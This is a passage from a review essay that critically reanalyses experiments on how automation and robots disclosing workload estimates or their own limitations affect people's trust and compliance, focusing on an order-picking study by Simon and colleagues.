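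Missing a case of overload also matters more when the software reports on somebody else. An overloaded manager the software overlooks can still ask for help. But a manager who is used to seeing notes about her nurses may assume that a nurse without a note is coping. This is reliance in Meyer's sense, and counting accepted or rejected proposals about flagged nurses would not reveal the mistake.

### Army pilots who could see their own workload

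Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested what happens when automation shows pilots an estimate of their own workload. The participants were 24 army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. They had to do four tasks at once: put out warning lights, keep a drifting circle on a target, balance fuel between tanks, and retune a radio when they heard their call sign.

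Automation could take over any of these subtasks. The researchers set it to score about 80% (85% for the drifting circle), roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so handing over a task was not always the better choice. When the task model's score rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the subtask whose automation would bring the most relief, and when the score fell below a lower threshold, the system picked one to give back.

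Each pilot worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions. With *voluntary* handoff, an on-screen switch turned red to suggest handing a task over or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. With *forced* handoff, the system made the change and the pilot could not overrule it. With the *transparent* display, pilots also saw a panel with their estimated workload, both thresholds and some controls over how the system chose. With the *opaque* display, they saw only the switches.

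With the opaque display and forced handoff, the system adapted silently. Pilots with the transparent display and forced handoff could see why the system had acted but could not accept or reject its action. Compliance was possible only with voluntary handoff, and there even pilots with the opaque display had some information about their workload, because they knew from training that a red switch meant the system had classified them as overloaded. The panel added figures, thresholds and controls to this cruder disclosure.

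The report gives the share of time for which automation was switched on, which the researchers call reliance (a different meaning again from Meyer's), but not the number of suggestions that pilots accepted. With voluntary handoff, this share was 15% with the opaque display and 9% with the transparent one. The shares varied widely between pilots, and the researchers found no reliable effect of the display. The shares cannot be converted into compliance, because a pilot who accepts one suggestion and leaves the automation on for two minutes has a higher share than one who accepts four and soon takes each task back.

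The standard deviation of the modelled workload was more than 8 points with voluntary handoff and less than 2 with forced handoff, which suggests that pilots responded differently from one another to the suggestions. Some probably kept tasks that the system advised them to give up, but this is an inference from the spread of scores rather than a count of decisions.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, worsened multitasking and made it harder to anticipate what would happen next. They recommend an opaque display with voluntary handoff as the default. Their averages do not fit their case against the transparent display. The table restores the performance scores to their original direction, so higher values are better in the first four rows.

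| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Pilots with the panel multitasked better and responded better to warning lights, the only two of the ten workload measures that differed significantly between the displays. They also anticipated more. Their NASA-TLX ratings hardly changed, and only understanding was better with the opaque display. The researchers had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher values would mean more workload, and they may have lost track of this when they interpreted the results. Unless the table is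 wrong, the experiment gives no reason to hide workload estimates from pilots.

The evidence for voluntary handoff is stronger, since understanding was higher with it on both displays. Part of that gain may come from the test, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and pilots who had worked the switches themselves remembered more easily. The display also made no significant difference to trust. With voluntary handoff, pilots rated their understanding of the system at 5.1 out of 7 whether or not they could see its thresholds.

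### A robot that showed its view of the person

People may not pay much attention to what a machine tells them about their own state. Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested this with goals and reasons instead of workload. Forty participants, mostly students, watched the outside of a building on one screen while a simulated robot searched the inside. They clicked a button for each person, vehicle or danger they saw, and warned the robot when someone approached the door.

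A second screen always showed icons for the robot's goal, its reason and the outcome it expected. In half the scenarios, the screen also showed three icons for what the robot took to be the participant's goal, reason and expected outcome. Separately, in half the scenarios, the robot interrupted to ask what the participant was prioritizing. Each participant completed all four combinations, which took about six minutes each.

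The additional icons had no significant overall effect on correct identifications, reaction time, workload, trust or awareness of the situation. Awareness scores did not reliably improve even though the icons on the screen contained the answers to between half and two-thirds of the awareness questions. Scores for understanding and predicting events were higher with the additional icons, but not significantly (*p* = .07). Lakhmani gives identical test values for these two scores, so one set may be a copying error.

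The icons mattered only in combination with the questions. When the robot showed only its own reasoning, participants correctly identified fewer events if it asked questions. When it also showed its view of the participant, the questions made no difference. Lakhmani suggests that the additional icons also took up some attention, which removed the advantage of working with a robot that asked no questions. The effect was small. Averaged over both displays, participants identified 26.9 of 28 events without questions and 26.5 with them.

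Lakhmani attributes the weak results to people already knowing their own status and having no reason to check a robot's assessment of it unless their task depends on that assessment. The robot's assessment was also correct by design, so participants never had an error to notice and correct. This explanation applies much less to a message about a colleague. A ward manager doesn't already know how busy every nurse is, and she needs that information to decide whether to move one.

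The experiment did not test compliance, because the robot proposed nothing that participants could accept or reject. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) used a similar display with 32 participants, but varied the robot's communication style and the amount of work, not what the robot disclosed about the person. The amount of work affected performance more than the communication style did.

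Wright and colleagues also cite a study by Rau and co-workers on whether people accept a robot's suggestions. Chinese participants accepted them more readily when the robot spoke indirectly, while German participants were less likely to follow the indirect robot than the direct one. People may therefore respond differently to "You are overloaded" than to "Would it help if I took this?", even when both are based on the same workload estimate.

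### A trainer that gives the user's performance as a reason

In some settings, the machine reports good news about a person to justify asking for more. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023) built a small robot that leads older people through arm exercises and counts their correct repetitions with a camera. They tested it with 21 residents of an independent living facility, aged 75 to 85, who each did two sessions of six exercises.

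In one session, the robot explained each exercise and picked the number of repetitions at random. In the other, it set the number according to how well the person was doing and explained why. After a good set, it said it was raising the number because the person had done well. Halfway through, it asked whether the person wanted more repetitions, fewer or the same, and followed the answer.

On a 7-point scale, participants rated the robot that gave reasons as more useful (5.8 against 5.0), slightly easier to use (6.2 against 6.0) and slightly more agreeable (6.2 against 6.0). All three differences were statistically significant. Trust (5.8 against 5.6) and intention to use the robot again (6.1 against 5.8) did not differ significantly.

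Two other changes accompanied the disclosure, so the ratings can't show how much it contributed. A trainer that silently adjusted the exercises to the person's ability, or asked for the person's preference without commenting on performance, might have received the same ratings. Aharony and colleagues also excluded four people who noticed no difference between the sessions and two because of technical problems, so the averages describe the 15 people most likely to respond to the change.

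"Acceptance" in this study means a favourable attitude to using the robot, not agreement to a proposal. The closest measure of compliance is the share of requested repetitions that participants completed, which was 73% when the robot adapted and gave reasons and 65% when it did not. The difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .068). The measure also doesn't separate refusal from inability, because a person who stops at seven repetitions out of ten may be unwilling or just tired. The adaptive robot also chose repetition targets to suit each person, which makes them easier to reach even without an explanation.

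The information concerned performance, not workload, but the two can be related. A person who completes every repetition appears to have strength to spare, and the robot uses this to justify adding more. Ward software would use the same reasoning if it supported an extra assignment by disclosing that a nurse was ahead of schedule.

### Robots that adapted without saying so

A machine can use an estimate of a teammate's workload without telling anyone about it. Aygun and colleagues, at Tufts University, put pairs of people on a simulated space station with two robots. The people had to mark rock formations on a map as reports came in by radio, and work with the robots to keep the station's power tubes running. When a tube was damaged, a person had to switch it off from the corridor, a robot had to repair it, and a person had to switch it on again. Each ten-minute trial had 45 map reports and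 24 damaged tubes, and both came faster as the trial went on.

In the ordinary condition, the robots patrolled the station's three wings and announced that a wing had a broken tube, without saying which one. In the adaptive condition, the software checked both people's pupils every 30 seconds. If either person exceeded the threshold, the robots changed their behaviour for the next 30 seconds. A robot that found a damaged tube announced its exact position, waited beside it and reminded people that it was ready. While it waited, it could miss new damage elsewhere. The messages that Aygun and colleagues describe are all about tubes, not anyone's workload.

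Teams repaired an average of 8.5 tubes with the adaptive robots and 4.5 with the ordinary ones. They permanently lost 9.2 tubes with the adaptive robots, compared with 12.2 with the ordinary ones. They also marked more formations correctly with the adaptive robots (20.2 against 16.6), but that difference was not significant.

These results show that the adaptive robots were more helpful, but not that sensing workload made them so. The robots gave people the number of the broken tube, which would have been useful at any time. They also spent 80% of the adaptive trials in their helpful mode, so the workload estimate seldom led them to do anything else. A peak in either person's workload was enough to trigger this mode, so if the peaks were independent, each person would need to exceed the threshold in only about 55% of the checks, because 1 − 0.45² is about 0.80.

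Aygun and colleagues argue, but did not test, that robots always in the helpful mode would do worse because they would stop looking for new damage. A useful comparison would be a robot that entered this mode as often as the adaptive robots but at random times. Any remaining advantage for the adaptive robots would then come from detecting workload.

The sample was also small. Of 24 pairs, the researchers lost 8 to technical faults and excluded 3 more because neither person ever crossed the threshold. The result therefore describes only the 13 pairs in which the robots changed their behaviour, and teams in general might gain less.

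Aygun and colleagues did not report compliance. People could respond to a reminder by going to the tube or by carrying on with the map, but the number of repairs doesn't show how often they followed a reminder, because they could also find a tube themselves and call a robot to it.

Unlike the robot in *How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot*, none of these machines told one person about another's workload before a decision. The space-station robots could have, because the software estimated each person's workload separately. Instead, they addressed their reminders to both people, including the one whose pupils had set off the change. They might have asked the less busy person to go to the tube and given their partner's overload as a reason.

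## The experiment that varied both disclosures

In a simulated order-picking workshop, a robot asked a supervisor for permission to take stock from a human colleague. In some requests it said how busy the colleague was, which the space-station robots had not done, and in some it admitted that it had not checked the warehouse. Loïck Simon and his co-workers at Lab-STICC, a French research laboratory, ran the experiment with 53 industrial engineering students (17 women and 36 men, with an average age of 21).

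Simon, Clément Guérin, Philippe Rauffet, Christine Chauvin and Eric Martin published *How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* in an engineering journal in 2023. Judging by its design, the paper very probably reports this experiment, since it has the same short-sighted industrial robot, the same two kinds of disclosure, and the same measures of trust and perceived risk. Simon and colleagues call the study exploratory, so its results are better for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them.

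### A robot that saw only its own stock

Order picking means collecting the products for each customer's order. In the simulated workshop, a human worker and a robot prepared different orders at separate workstations. A conveyor loop brought them products from a shared warehouse. Occasionally, the robot warned that it might run out of a product and asked to take some from the worker's stock. The student played the team's supervisor and accepted or rejected each request.

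The robot looked only at its own stock and never checked the warehouse, so it would make the same request whether or not the warehouse had more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has two gearboxes left and needs five, while its colleague has six. Taking the colleague's gearboxes is pointless if the warehouse has forty more, but if it has none, the transfer may be the only way to complete the robot's order, though it could leave the colleague short.

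The researchers call the robot "myopic". Its blind spot was permanent, and the students did not know how reliable its requests were. A supervisor deciding on a transfer has to consider whether it is necessary and how much it will burden the colleague. The admission about the warehouse is relevant to the first question, and the message about workload is relevant to the second.

### Six versions of the request

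The researchers combined two versions of the first disclosure with three versions of the second.

| The robot's blind spot | The colleague's workload |
|---|---|
| Hidden: the robot warns of a shortage | Not mentioned |
| Hidden | Less busy than the robot |
| Hidden | Busier than the robot, and the request may disrupt the colleague's work |
| Admitted: the robot adds that it did not consider the warehouse stock | Not mentioned |
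| Admitted | Less busy than the robot |
| Admitted | Busier than the robot, and the request may disrupt the colleague's work |

When the robot did not disclose its blind spot, students could assume that it had checked the warehouse. Disclosing the blind spot was a limitation disclosure in the strict sense, unlike the confidence scores and accuracy figures in most of the experiments on AI limits.

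The workload message compares the colleague with the robot, so a "busier" colleague is not necessarily overloaded. A worker with four orders waiting is busier than a robot with one but may be coping well. The comparison also discloses the robot's relative workload. If the robot has less to do than its colleague, it can probably wait for more stock. A student might therefore reject the robot's request so that the busier workstation stays supplied, even if they don't think the colleague is under strain.

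The researchers' description of the busier condition also includes a warning that the transfer might disrupt the colleague's work. The less-busy condition has no matching assurance that the transfer would do no harm. If students saw the warning, it could explain some of the difference between the conditions, because they would have learned about a consequence of the transfer as well as the colleague's workload.

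The team labels hiding the blind spot as transparency level 2 and admitting it as level 3. Both workload messages are level 1, with a plus sign for good news and a minus sign for bad news.

### Three comparisons of acceptance

The researchers recorded a decision after each request and used logistic regression to estimate how the conditions changed the odds of acceptance. Each odds ratio in the table is the odds in the first column divided by the odds in the second.

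| Condition with higher acceptance | Condition with lower acceptance | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload not mentioned | Colleague busier | 8.47 | < .001 |
| Blind spot admitted, colleague less busy | Blind spot hidden, colleague busier | 7.29 | < .01 |
| Blind spot admitted, workload not mentioned | Blind spot hidden, colleague busier | 2.5 | .08 |

With an odds ratio of 8.47, a student who accepted 10% of requests when the colleague was busier would accept 48% when the robot did not mention workload.

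This first comparison sets bad news against no news, so students may have reacted to the bad news or to any mention of workload. The other two comparisons help to separate these explanations. Both have the same condition in the second column, so dividing one odds ratio by the other removes it:

7.29 / 2.5 ≈ 2.9.

The odds of acceptance were 2.9 times as high when students were told that a colleague was less busy as when workload wasn't mentioned. The blind spot was admitted in both cases. This suggests that students responded to the content of the workload message and did not simply become more cautious when they received one. But the ratio was calculated from two uncertain estimates and not tested for significance, and its true value could be close to 1.

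The estimate of 2.5 is also uncertain. If its *p*-value comes from an ordinary test, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to about 7. Acceptance may have been much higher, or no different, when the robot admitted its blind spot and did not mention the workload.

The second and third comparisons are also easy to misread because they change both disclosures at once. In each, the robot that disclosed its blind spot gained more acceptance than the robot that did not. This does not show that disclosing limits makes people more willing to comply, because the robot that did not disclose its blind spot also reported a busier colleague, which could account for the whole difference.

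The odds ratio of 7.29 therefore combines the effects of both changes. Replacing "busier" with "less busy" must have raised the odds of acceptance by a factor of more than 7.29 if the admission lowered them, and by a smaller factor if the admission raised them.

*How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* reports that disclosure also affected how well students performed and how long they took, but not their mental workload. The longer messages are therefore unlikely to have lowered acceptance by overloading the students themselves.

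### What the admission might have done

None of the three comparisons changes only the admission. Its effect can be estimated if the two disclosures acted independently, meaning that the admission multiplied the odds of acceptance by the same amount whatever the robot disclosed about workload. The third comparison would then be the product of two effects, the admission and the removal of the bad news about workload. Dividing by 8.47 leaves the admission:

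2.5 / 8.47 ≈ 0.30.

On this assumption, admitting the blind spot cut the odds of acceptance by about 70%. A student who accepted 78% of requests from a robot that hid its blind spot would accept about 52% from one that admitted it. This drop is plausible because a supervisor who knows that nobody has checked the warehouse has less reason to think the transfer is necessary.

Under the same assumption, replacing "busier" with "less busy" in the workload disclosure would multiply the odds by about 25 (7.29 / 0.295). That would raise a student's probability from 30% to 91%.

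The researchers report, however, that the disclosures interacted, so the effect of one depended on the other. The 0.30 could therefore be an average of two very different effects. The table shows three patterns of acceptance, all based on an invented rate of 30% when the blind spot was hidden and the colleague was busier.

| Blind spot | Workload | Admission always has the same effect | Admission matters only when the colleague is busier | Admission matters only when workload is not mentioned |
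|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Not mentioned | 78% | 52% | 92% |
| Hidden | Busier | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Admitted | Not mentioned | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Admitted | Busier | 11% | 4% | 30% |

All three patterns fit the reported 2.5 and 8.47, if 8.47 is an average over the hidden and admitted versions. In the middle pattern, for example, the odds ratio for leaving out the bad news is 2.5 when the blind spot is hidden and 28.7 when it is admitted. Averaging these on the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses gives √(2.5 × 28.7), or 8.47. But a designer would draw different conclusions from each pattern. In the middle one, admitting the blind spot reduces acceptance only when the colleague is busier. In the last, admitting it greatly reduces acceptance when the robot does not mention workload, but does not reduce it when the colleague is busier.

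The 8.47 might be the effect of workload for only one version of the robot rather than an average, since a regression that includes an interaction can give either. If it applies only to the robot that hid its blind spot, 0.30 is the effect of admitting the blind spot when workload is not mentioned. The effect of the admission when the colleague is busier would remain unknown.

There is a reason to expect some interaction between the two disclosures. If a transfer would barely disrupt the colleague, a supervisor might approve it even if it is probably unnecessary, so the admission would change few decisions. If it would seriously disrupt the colleague, the supervisor might refuse even if the warehouse is probably empty. The admission should matter most between these extremes, where the transfer is worth the disruption only if it is needed.

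But the reported odds ratios don't demonstrate an interaction. As evidence for one, the researchers cite the two comparisons that change both disclosures. Two independent effects could produce the same figures, as in the first pattern in the table. To show an interaction, the researchers would need to compare the effect of a busier colleague when the blind spot is hidden with its effect when the blind spot is admitted.

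Even assuming independence, 0.30 would be a rough estimate. If 8.47 were exact, the interval around 2.5 would still leave a range of about 0.1 to 0.8. But 8.47 is uncertain too, since its *p*-value is compatible with a confidence interval as wide as 2.4 to 30. The figures suggest that the admission lowered acceptance in at least some conditions, but they give little idea of how much.

### Problems with comparing the two disclosures

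Each student judged a series of requests with different disclosures. This design suits workload, which can change from one request to the next, but works less well for a permanent blind spot. Once the robot has admitted that it ignores the warehouse, a student may remember this when a later request omits the admission, so the experiment will tend to underestimate the effect of admitting it. A student might instead assume that the robot checks the warehouse only sometimes. Separate groups, one of which never saw the admission, would avoid the problem.

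The workload disclosure could be good news, bad news or absent, but the disclosure about the robot's analysis was never good news, such as "I checked the warehouse and it is empty." The experiment therefore can't show whether students react to good and bad news about an analysis as they do to such news about a colleague.

The strength of the two messages also can't be measured in a common unit. If the robot had said that nine out of ten of its past requests were unnecessary, or that the colleague was busier by a single order, the admission might have had the larger effect. The experiment used only one version of each message, so even a clear difference between their effects would not show that people care more about colleagues than about an AI's limits.

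### Repeated decisions by the same students

Each student made several decisions, probably more than one per condition. The researchers compared trust ratings for accepted and rejected requests using a test whose statistic, as computed in R, counts pairs of one accepted and one rejected request. They report a value of 55,450. Six decisions from each of 53 students would total 318, which can form at most 25,281 such pairs (159 × 159). Reaching the reported value requires at least 471 decisions, or about nine per student.

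Several hundred decisions by 53 students are weaker evidence than the same number by different people. The researchers' regression partly allows for this by giving each student an individual baseline, so a student who accepts nearly everything does not distort the comparison. But it assumes that all students respond equally strongly to a disclosure. If ten students always refuse to disturb a busier colleague and the rest ignore workload, each new refusal by one of the ten looks like further evidence of a general effect, and the *p*-values could be too small. The researchers also dropped terms from the model in steps, based on how well each version fitted the data, which tends to make the remaining effects look more certain than they are.

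Because of the individual baselines, the odds ratios describe the change for a given student. The ratio for the whole group will be smaller if students differ widely in how readily they accept requests, so an odds ratio of 8.47 can't be applied directly to the group's overall acceptance rate.

### Students in a simulated workshop

The participants were engineering students of similar age and education. Their field teaches people to balance the load between workstations, so they may have given more weight to a difference in workload than other supervisors would. Neither their affinity for technology nor their general readiness to trust it had a significant effect on acceptance. But engineering students probably vary less in these attitudes than a factory's staff, which makes such an effect harder to find.

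A simulation also removes most of the consequences. A real supervisor who takes stock from a busy worker may face a complaint, and one who refuses the robot may have to explain a late order. She may also know the worker and how well he copes under pressure. The students had little to go on except the robot's message, so it may have influenced them more than it would a real supervisor. But the effect could also be larger in a real workshop, where someone would be harmed by a bad decision.

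### A related experiment on ship maintenance

No other team appears to have repeated the order-picking experiment. The most similar study is the same team's work on maintenance planning on merchant ships. *Trust in an autonomous agent for predictive maintenance* (Simon, 2022) reported on that study before the 2023 article appeared, so it is better seen as a parallel study than as a follow-up.

Thirty-nine industrial engineering students worked with an AI that proposed bringing a maintenance job forward or postponing it. They could accept the proposal or keep the original date. The AI was right 90% of the time, and the students knew this. Every version of the display gave some information about the AI's analysis and the ship's environment. The researchers then added information about the system's reliability, about risks to equipment and logistics, or about both.

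*Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust* (Simon, Rauffet and Guerin, 2024) describes these additions as transparency about analytical uncertainty and about environmental projections. The experiment also varied the situation's criticality (moderate or high). Participants complied less when the AI disclosed its environmental projections in a high-criticality situation.

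As in the order-picking study, acceptance was lower when participants were told what might go wrong outside the AI's own analysis. The maintenance study also found that the effect of such information can depend on how much is at stake. But its participants were told about a risk to a ship's equipment, not a colleague's workload, and about the reliability of a 90% accurate system, which is very different from an admission that the AI has ignored the warehouse. The maintenance study therefore cannot confirm the 8.47 or supply the missing effect of the admission. Both studies also came from the same laboratory and used similar students, so any weakness in the sample or the general method could affect both.

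In a later conference paper, *Integrating agent transparency adaptation mechanisms into Human-Machine Cooperation*, Simon, Guerin and colleagues (2024) consider how an agent could adapt its transparency. A robot might, for example, mention its blind spot about the warehouse only when the supervisor has not yet learned of it. The order-picking experiment gives little guidance on when that would be wise, because it doesn't isolate the admission's effect on a supervisor hearing it for the first time.

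## Why disclosing a negative state can lower acceptance

Students in the order-picking study accepted far fewer requests when the robot reported that a colleague was busier than when it did not mention workload. At least five explanations fit this result, and more than one may be true. The explanation matters to a designer. If the message reveals a real drawback to accepting, lower acceptance may be the right outcome. If it mainly makes the robot look foolish for asking, the designer could have the robot wait until the colleague is free.

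### A reasoned refusal

The simplest explanation is that the supervisor learned something relevant from the message. This assumes that taking stock from a busier worker does more harm, that a supervisor should refuse a transfer whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, and that the message raises her estimate of the harm. If so, she will refuse some requests she would otherwise have accepted.

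Let *q* be the probability that the transfer is necessary, *B* the benefit if it is, and *C* the harm to the colleague's work. She should accept when

*q* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / *B*.

Suppose a necessary transfer saves 10 minutes on the robot's order (the numbers here are invented). If the transfer takes 3 minutes of a less busy colleague's time, the supervisor should accept the request whenever she thinks the transfer is more than 30% likely to be necessary. If it takes 7 minutes of a busier colleague's time, she needs to be more than 70% sure. A supervisor who puts the probability at 50% therefore accepts the first request and refuses the second, although her opinion of the robot is the same in both cases.

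This explanation can fit almost any refusal if one assumes enough harm. The students knew that the colleague was busier, but not how many minutes the colleague would lose to the transfer. A fair test would have to specify the harm in advance. For instance, the robot could report that the colleague is busier but will not need the product until tomorrow. If supervisors still refused just as often, harm to the colleague's work could not be the reason. If the explanation is right, refusals should also rise with the length of the delay the robot reports.

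### Risk and the influence of trust

The study favors a different explanation. In this account, people decide whether to follow an AI mainly by how much they trust its message, but perceived risk weakens the effect of that trust. Learning that a colleague is busier raises perceived risk. Trust should then have less effect on the decision, so even a supervisor who trusts the robot's message may refuse.

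The idea comes from the alarm experiment by Chancey and Handley. Eighty-eight people worked on a simulated flight task while a separate system sent them signals. Each person used both a 90% reliable and a 60% reliable version of the system. For some people the errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. Participants rated their trust on three grounds: how well the system performed, how it worked, and what its designers meant it to do.

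Of the two behaviours, false alarms changed only compliance and misses changed only reliance. Chancey and Handley nevertheless concluded that the two behaviours do not reflect two types of trust. Trust helped to explain why people complied less with a system that gave more false alarms, but when the three grounds for trust were analysed separately, this held only in the high-risk group. In that group, the system's purpose was the ground that mattered for compliance.

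In that experiment, trust mattered more when risk was high. If the order-picking students had behaved the same way, learning that a colleague was busier would have strengthened the influence of trust on their decisions, but the researchers' explanation depends on that influence weakening.

The two experiments also involved different risks. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same 88-person design, argues that trust can mediate behaviour when operators recognize the risk of *not* depending on the system. An operator who fears ignoring a real alarm has a reason to think carefully about whether the alarm is trustworthy. In the workshop, the robot warned that doing what it asked could disrupt a colleague. A supervisor worried about that can avoid the risk by refusing, however much she trusts the robot.

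Risk can also change whom people trust. Pearson (2016) gave participants conflicting advice from an automated tool and a person about the safest route for a military convoy. Trust in the human adviser rose with perceived risk, and trust in the automation fell as workload increased. The researchers' explanation is about how strongly trust influences a decision, which neither result shows.

Their explanation is easy to confuse with a reasoned refusal, because risk lowers acceptance in both. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show the difference. In it, half the supervisors trust the robot's message a little and half trust it a lot.

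| Colleague | Trust in the message | Acceptance if harm raises the bar | Acceptance if risk weakens trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less busy | Low | 50% | 50% |
| Less busy | High | 90% | 90% |
| Busier | Low | 10% | 28% |
| Busier | High | 50% | 32% |

Overall acceptance falls from 70% to 30% in both columns. If harm raises the threshold for acceptance, high trust multiplies the odds of acceptance by nine whether or not the colleague is busier. If risk weakens trust, high trust multiplies the odds by nine when the colleague is less busy but by only about 1.2 when the colleague is busier.

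An experimenter could tell these patterns apart by giving some supervisors evidence that the robot's requests are usually necessary, giving others evidence that they often aren't, and varying the colleague's workload in both groups. The order-picking researchers instead treated the admission about the warehouse as a stand-in for trust in the message, and the workload report as one for the situation. The comparisons they cite changed both disclosures at once, so those comparisons can't be used to tell whether trust lost its influence.

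### Fairness to the colleague

A supervisor may think it wrong for a less busy teammate to solve its problem by adding to a busier one's work. If she also feels responsible for dividing the work fairly, learning from the message that a transfer would do this gives her a reason to refuse it. She might refuse even when the transfer would save the team time overall.

Unfairness and harm are hard to separate here because a busier worker probably also loses more time, and the researchers did not report any rating of fairness. A study could separate them by keeping the lost time constant and changing who loses it. If supervisors protected a busy second robot as often as a busy human, fairness to a person could not explain their refusals. If acceptance recovered once the human colleague had offered to help, with the transfer taking the same number of minutes, that would favour fairness over simple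 harm as the explanation.

Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher at Surrey Business School, has found that perceived fairness affects whether people obey robots. SKEMA's interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi* describes experiments in which people followed instructions from a robot less than the same instructions from a person, because they felt the robot treated them with less respect. In one experiment, they followed a sign more than a robot. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how unfamiliar the robot seemed, and the robot's lack of authority did not explain it.

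Pitardi suggests that a robot asking people to give something up for others seems unable to understand sacrifice. That would fit a robot that asks for a busy worker's stock, but her participants judged how the robot treated them, not how it treated a third person. An unfair request also isn't always less acceptable from a machine. She found that people complied more with a robot than with a human when the instruction itself seemed discriminatory, for instance when it gave other groups priority. They may have seen the robot as impartial.

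### What the request implies about the robot

The workload message might also lower the supervisor's opinion of the robot. She may expect a sensible teammate who knows a colleague is busy to wait or ask someone else. Because the robot acknowledges that she is busy but asks anyway, she may conclude that it is inconsiderate or badly designed and be less willing to comply with its requests.

Disclosing a colleague's workload could instead raise acceptance, because a robot that volunteers a fact against its own request may look honest. An experimenter could test which effect is stronger by showing the workload on a wall display that the robot cannot access. Supervisors would know just as much about the harm and the unfairness, but they would have no evidence that the robot had knowingly asked a busy person. If they accepted more requests than supervisors who learned of the workload from the robot,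 the robot's apparent lack of judgement would account for the difference. A bad impression of the robot should also lower acceptance of later requests, including some that affect nobody else.

People may keep complying with a robot's requests even after they come to think badly of it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, a home companion robot that either worked correctly or behaved erratically made several unusual requests of participants. The errors lowered their ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much effect on whether they complied. Compliance did vary with the kind of request, such as whether its effects were reversible. This favours explanations based on the consequences of accepting over those based on the robot's reputation, although a robot that malfunctions differs from one that seems inconsiderate.

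Research on people who admit to using AI provides better evidence that a truthful disclosure can damage the discloser's reputation. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examined these admissions across tasks ranging from communication to art and across different roles, including supervisors and subordinates. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and people consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less.

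In one experiment recounted by Glessmer (2025), students trusted a teacher less when the teacher disclosed using AI to grade a test than when the teacher credited a teaching assistant or said nothing about help. Changing the wording did not prevent the loss of trust, and Schilke and Reimann found the same loss whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They attribute it to *legitimacy*, or how well a person's conduct fits what others consider proper. In a follow-up experiment, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, disclosure made people's conduct seem less typical, then less committed, then less authentic, and so lowered trust.

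The analogy with the workshop robot has limits. The teacher disclosed how she did her own work, while the robot disclosed somebody else's condition. People may expect a teacher to grade tests herself, but nobody expects a robot to work without AI. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a human who disclosed using AI less than an autonomous AI doing the same task, which suggests that the penalty depends on having a human role. They also measured trust in the discloser, whereas the supervisor had to decide on a proposal that affected a third party.

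The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports that trust falls further when AI use is discovered later than when it is disclosed. If something similar happens with robots, a robot that hid a colleague's workload might win a few approvals but lose them once the supervisor found out.

### Bad news as a prompt to check

Perhaps bad news of any kind makes people look harder at a request, and the content of the message hardly matters. This explanation assumes that supervisors approve routine requests without much thought, that a negative message interrupts this habit, and that supervisors often find a reason to refuse when they look more closely. If so, a message about an unrelated problem, such as a loose wheel on the robot, might have had the same effect as the workload message.

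But a closer look lowers acceptance only if it reveals a problem, so supervisors would be expected to keep accepting requests that are clearly sound. Acceptance also seemed to be higher when the robot said a colleague was less busy than when it didn't mention workload, although the researchers did not test that difference. Scrutiny of bad news can't explain such an increase, so the content of the message probably matters, at least when the news is good.

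A clearer test would use irrelevant bad news. If supervisors refused more requests after reading that a worker in another building was busy, neither harm nor unfairness to the colleague could explain it. An experimenter could also record what supervisors looked at before deciding. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured how often operators verified an aid's advice. Decision time is a weaker measure because longer messages take longer to read. In the order-picking study, completion times differed between disclosures, but so did message length.

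### What the workshop ratings can show

The order-picking students rated the robot and the situation after each request. Those who had accepted rated the robot as easier to understand (*p* = .008) and more reliable (*p* = .004) than those who had refused. They also reported more trust in its message (*p* < .001) and less risk (*p* = .038).

All five explanations are consistent with these ratings. A student who refused because the transfer would delay the colleague would probably report more risk, but so might one who refused because the transfer was unfair. Trust could be lower because the student formed a bad impression of the robot or because a closer look made the request seem doubtful. Acceptance could also be associated with both ratings if perceived risk weakened the influence of trust. To test this, the researchers would need to compare how strongly trust is associated with acceptance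 at different levels of risk.

The ratings also do not show that trust or risk caused any decision. The students gave their ratings after deciding, and someone who has just refused a request may judge it more harshly to justify the refusal.

Stable differences between students could also produce the association between trust and acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the students always rate their trust at 6 and accept 80% of requests, while the other half always rate it at 4 and accept 40%. The average rating is then about 5.3 for accepted requests and 4.5 for rejected ones. No student's trust changes in this example, so changes in trust can't explain why the same student accepts one request and refuses the next. The researchers' regression for acceptance gave each student an individual baseline, but their test of the ratings did not.

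The disclosure might affect a student's risk rating and decision separately. Learning that a colleague is busier could lead the student to refuse out of fairness and also to report more risk, even if perceived risk played no part in the refusal.

Research on alarms is a reason to take these possibilities seriously. Wiczorek and Manzey varied the reliability of an alarm system and found that perceived reliability predicted how often people responded, but they could not establish that trust mediated this relationship. People may act directly on how accurate they believe a machine is, and their answers to a trust questionnaire may reflect that same belief without trust itself affecting the decision.

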